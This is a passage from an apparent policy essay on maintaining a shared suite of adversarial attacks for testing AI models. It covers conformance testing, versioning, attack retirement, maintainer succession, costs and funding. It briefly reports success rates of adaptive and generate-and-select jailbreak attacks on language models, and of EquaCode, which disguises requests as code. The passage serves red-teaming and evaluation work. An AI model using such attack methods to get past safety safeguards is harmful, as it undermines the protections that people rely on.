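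A small test is also too easy to pass. With only 100 independent inputs, a port whose true rate was 9 points below a known 60% would score within two standard errors of 60% more often than not. The maintainers should choose an acceptable gap in advance, perhaps 2 points, and pass a port only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its difference from the reference lies within that gap. The port above has an interval from −3.2 to −0.8 points, so it fails. A port that disagreed with the reference on 20 inputs, ten in each direction, would have an interval of about ±0.9 points and pass.

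*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a useful way to check the test itself, adapted from earlier work by Kaplan. The researchers compare two samples from the same model, which have no real difference between them. Kaplan's method also included cases with a known difference. Maintainers of attack code could run the reference twice with different random seeds, which should pass, and then run copies with deliberate errors, which should fail.

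Testing 40 attacks on three models takes 120 comparisons, so a 5% threshold would produce about six false alarms even if every port were correct. Maintainers should therefore rerun a flagged port on fresh inputs before rejecting it.

### The software around the attacks

Chu and colleagues end their study of safety benchmarks with a checklist for authors. They ask authors to pin important packages to exact versions, include a short working example, state the Python version, avoid file paths that exist only on one machine, and explain the data format. They also ask for warnings on harmful content and periodic checks that everything still works, preferably in a container, which only one of the repositories they tested offered. The checklist would prevent most of the installation failures they found, but it does not cover whether an attack is correct, so a suite also needs the conformance tests.

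Because pinned packages go out of date, the maintainers should run the tests on a schedule in two environments, one pinned and one with the latest releases. If only the latest one fails, the likely cause is a change in someone else's software. If both fail, the maintainers have probably broken something themselves. Wolter and Veeramacheneni recommend tools that build a fresh environment, install the package and run its tests, which also shows whether the list of required packages is complete. For changes to the suite's own interface, CleverHans had a sensible rule of giving users six months' warning.

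### Recording what ran

In their README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the CleverHans maintainers also say that researchers reporting results should name the attack and its settings. They should use the latest numbered release or, when comparing with an earlier paper, the release that paper used. The README's example is a test accuracy of 71.3% under the FastGradientMethod attack in CleverHans v4.0.0, with a maximum perturbation of 0.3.

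The rule makes results comparable, but it can also preserve a bug. Someone comparing a new defence with an older paper would have to keep using the old release even after the maintainers had corrected its PGD. A better rule would require results from both releases in that case, the old one for comparison and the corrected one as the best estimate. The example also leaves out the versions of Python and the machine-learning framework.

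Owotogbe and colleagues propose recording such details and the tool's maintenance status in AI bills of materials, which are inventories of the models, data and software in an AI system. Each entry would also include the date someone checked that status and the rule they used.

Inventories like these would help most after someone found a bug such as the last-step error, because a company could search them for the affected versions and rerun only the tests that used those versions. The record would also need to include the conformance test result, since the exact commit identifies the attack code but doesn't establish that it works correctly.

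### Adding attacks, retiring them and replacing people

The suite should change only in numbered editions, perhaps once a year. To be added, a new attack would have to pass the conformance tests and, within the same query budget, succeed on inputs where the existing attacks fail. AttackBench stores every attack's results, so nobody has to rerun the old attacks to compare a new one with them.

Retiring an attack requires more caution, because an attack that fails on one model may work on another. In tests by Fang and colleagues, attacks that adapt to the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generate many prompts and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the adaptive attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time and the generate-and-select attacks 50.9%. EquaCode, which disguises requests as code, succeeded 2% of the time on one model and 100% on another. A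 reasonable rule would be to retire an attack only after it has added no unique successes on any model for two editions, and to keep its code in the archive so that people can repeat old results.

CSET notes that many ready-made testing tools have no active developer, and that without one they can't be updated with new attacks. At least two people, preferably with different employers, should be able to publish a release, so naming a contact, as CleverHans does, is not enough. The maintainers should also agree in advance on what happens if they all stop responding. For example, after 90 days a named organisation could take over the accounts and either appoint a new maintainer or mark the suite as unmaintained.

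### A rough yearly cost

This estimate assumes a suite of 40 attacks, half for image classifiers and half for language models. Two of the assumptions have some basis in evidence, and the other figures are guesses. Chu's two testers spent more than 220 hours on 27 repositories, or about four hours per tester on each repository. ART's maintainers closed 903 issues in roughly eight years, or about 110 a year.

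| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and repairs | 40 attacks, four times a year, 4 hours each | 640 |
| Bug reports | 110 reports, 3 hours each | 330 |
| Review of new attacks | 20 attacks, 16 hours each | 320 |
| Releases and documentation | 4 releases, 40 hours each | 160 |
| Human labels for the judge | 1,000 answers, two people, 3 minutes each | 100 |
| Total | | 1,550 |

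That is about one full-time job, which two people should share so that the suite doesn't depend on one person. Labour would cost about $150,000 a year, assuming that figure covers a full-time research software engineer including overheads, though the cost varies greatly by country.

Computing is cheaper, at about $17,000 a year for one graphics processor at an assumed $3 an hour. AutoAttack took almost 12 hours to test a large CIFAR-10 network on 10,000 images, so 1,000 images should take about 1.2 hours. At that rate, running 20 image attacks on five models takes 120 hours. Running 20 attacks on three language models takes 600 hours, assuming ten hours per attack on each model. Running both sets of attacks in both environments four times a year takes 5,760 hours.

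The total is roughly $170,000 a year. Halving or doubling the labour would give a range of about $90,000 to $320,000. If agents did half the checks and repairs, they would save about a fifth of the labour, though someone would still have to review their work. Building the suite would cost extra. The annual total is less than 2% of the $10 million the Pentagon requested for GARD's final year.

### Who could pay

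Research grants already pay for most of the development of new tools. Cinà and colleagues credit five European and Italian projects for supporting AttackBench, which suggests that a single tool may depend on several separate funding sources. Grants suit work with a clear end, such as adding a family of attacks or running a large comparison. They tend not to cover the maintenance that follows, and Chu and colleagues list short funding cycles among the reasons that benchmark code decays.

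Funds for open-source maintenance exist to pay for that later work. But a fund that favours software that many other programs depend on would probably pass over attack tools. Ecosyste.ms lists only one package that depends on CleverHans, although the library has more than 6,000 stars. Such a fund would also be more likely to pay for security fixes and compatibility than for checking whether PGD returns the right image.

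A software foundation can hold the project's name, accounts and release rights, so that the suite doesn't disappear when one employer loses interest. The Linux Foundation does this for ART, but it doesn't supply an engineer. A charitable foundation might pay for one, but its priorities could change when the grant ends.

Companies can easily afford the engineer and often need the tool themselves, but they tend to neglect tools that their own staff have stopped using, as IBM did with URET. A company that sells models also has a conflict of interest, because it would be paying for attacks that make its products look bad. It could contribute money or computing time, but it shouldn't decide alone which attacks or judges enter the suite.

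Government institutes have a more lasting need because testing models is part of their job. The UK's AI Security Institute already provides Inspect, a harness for evaluating many kinds of AI system. According to CSET, users must supply their own test data and write their own code for custom evaluations, so public money supports the shared software more than a standard set of attacks. An institute may also neglect attacks outside its remit, such as those on image classifiers, or keep its best attacks secret.

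The most promising arrangement is probably for an institute that uses the suite to employ the two part-time maintainers, while a foundation holds the accounts. The institute would notice quickly if the suite broke, and the foundation could find another employer if the institute's priorities changed. Research funders could then pay for the review of new attacks and require them to pass the conformance tests. At the rates assumed above, 16 hours of review would add about $1,500 to a grant for each attack.
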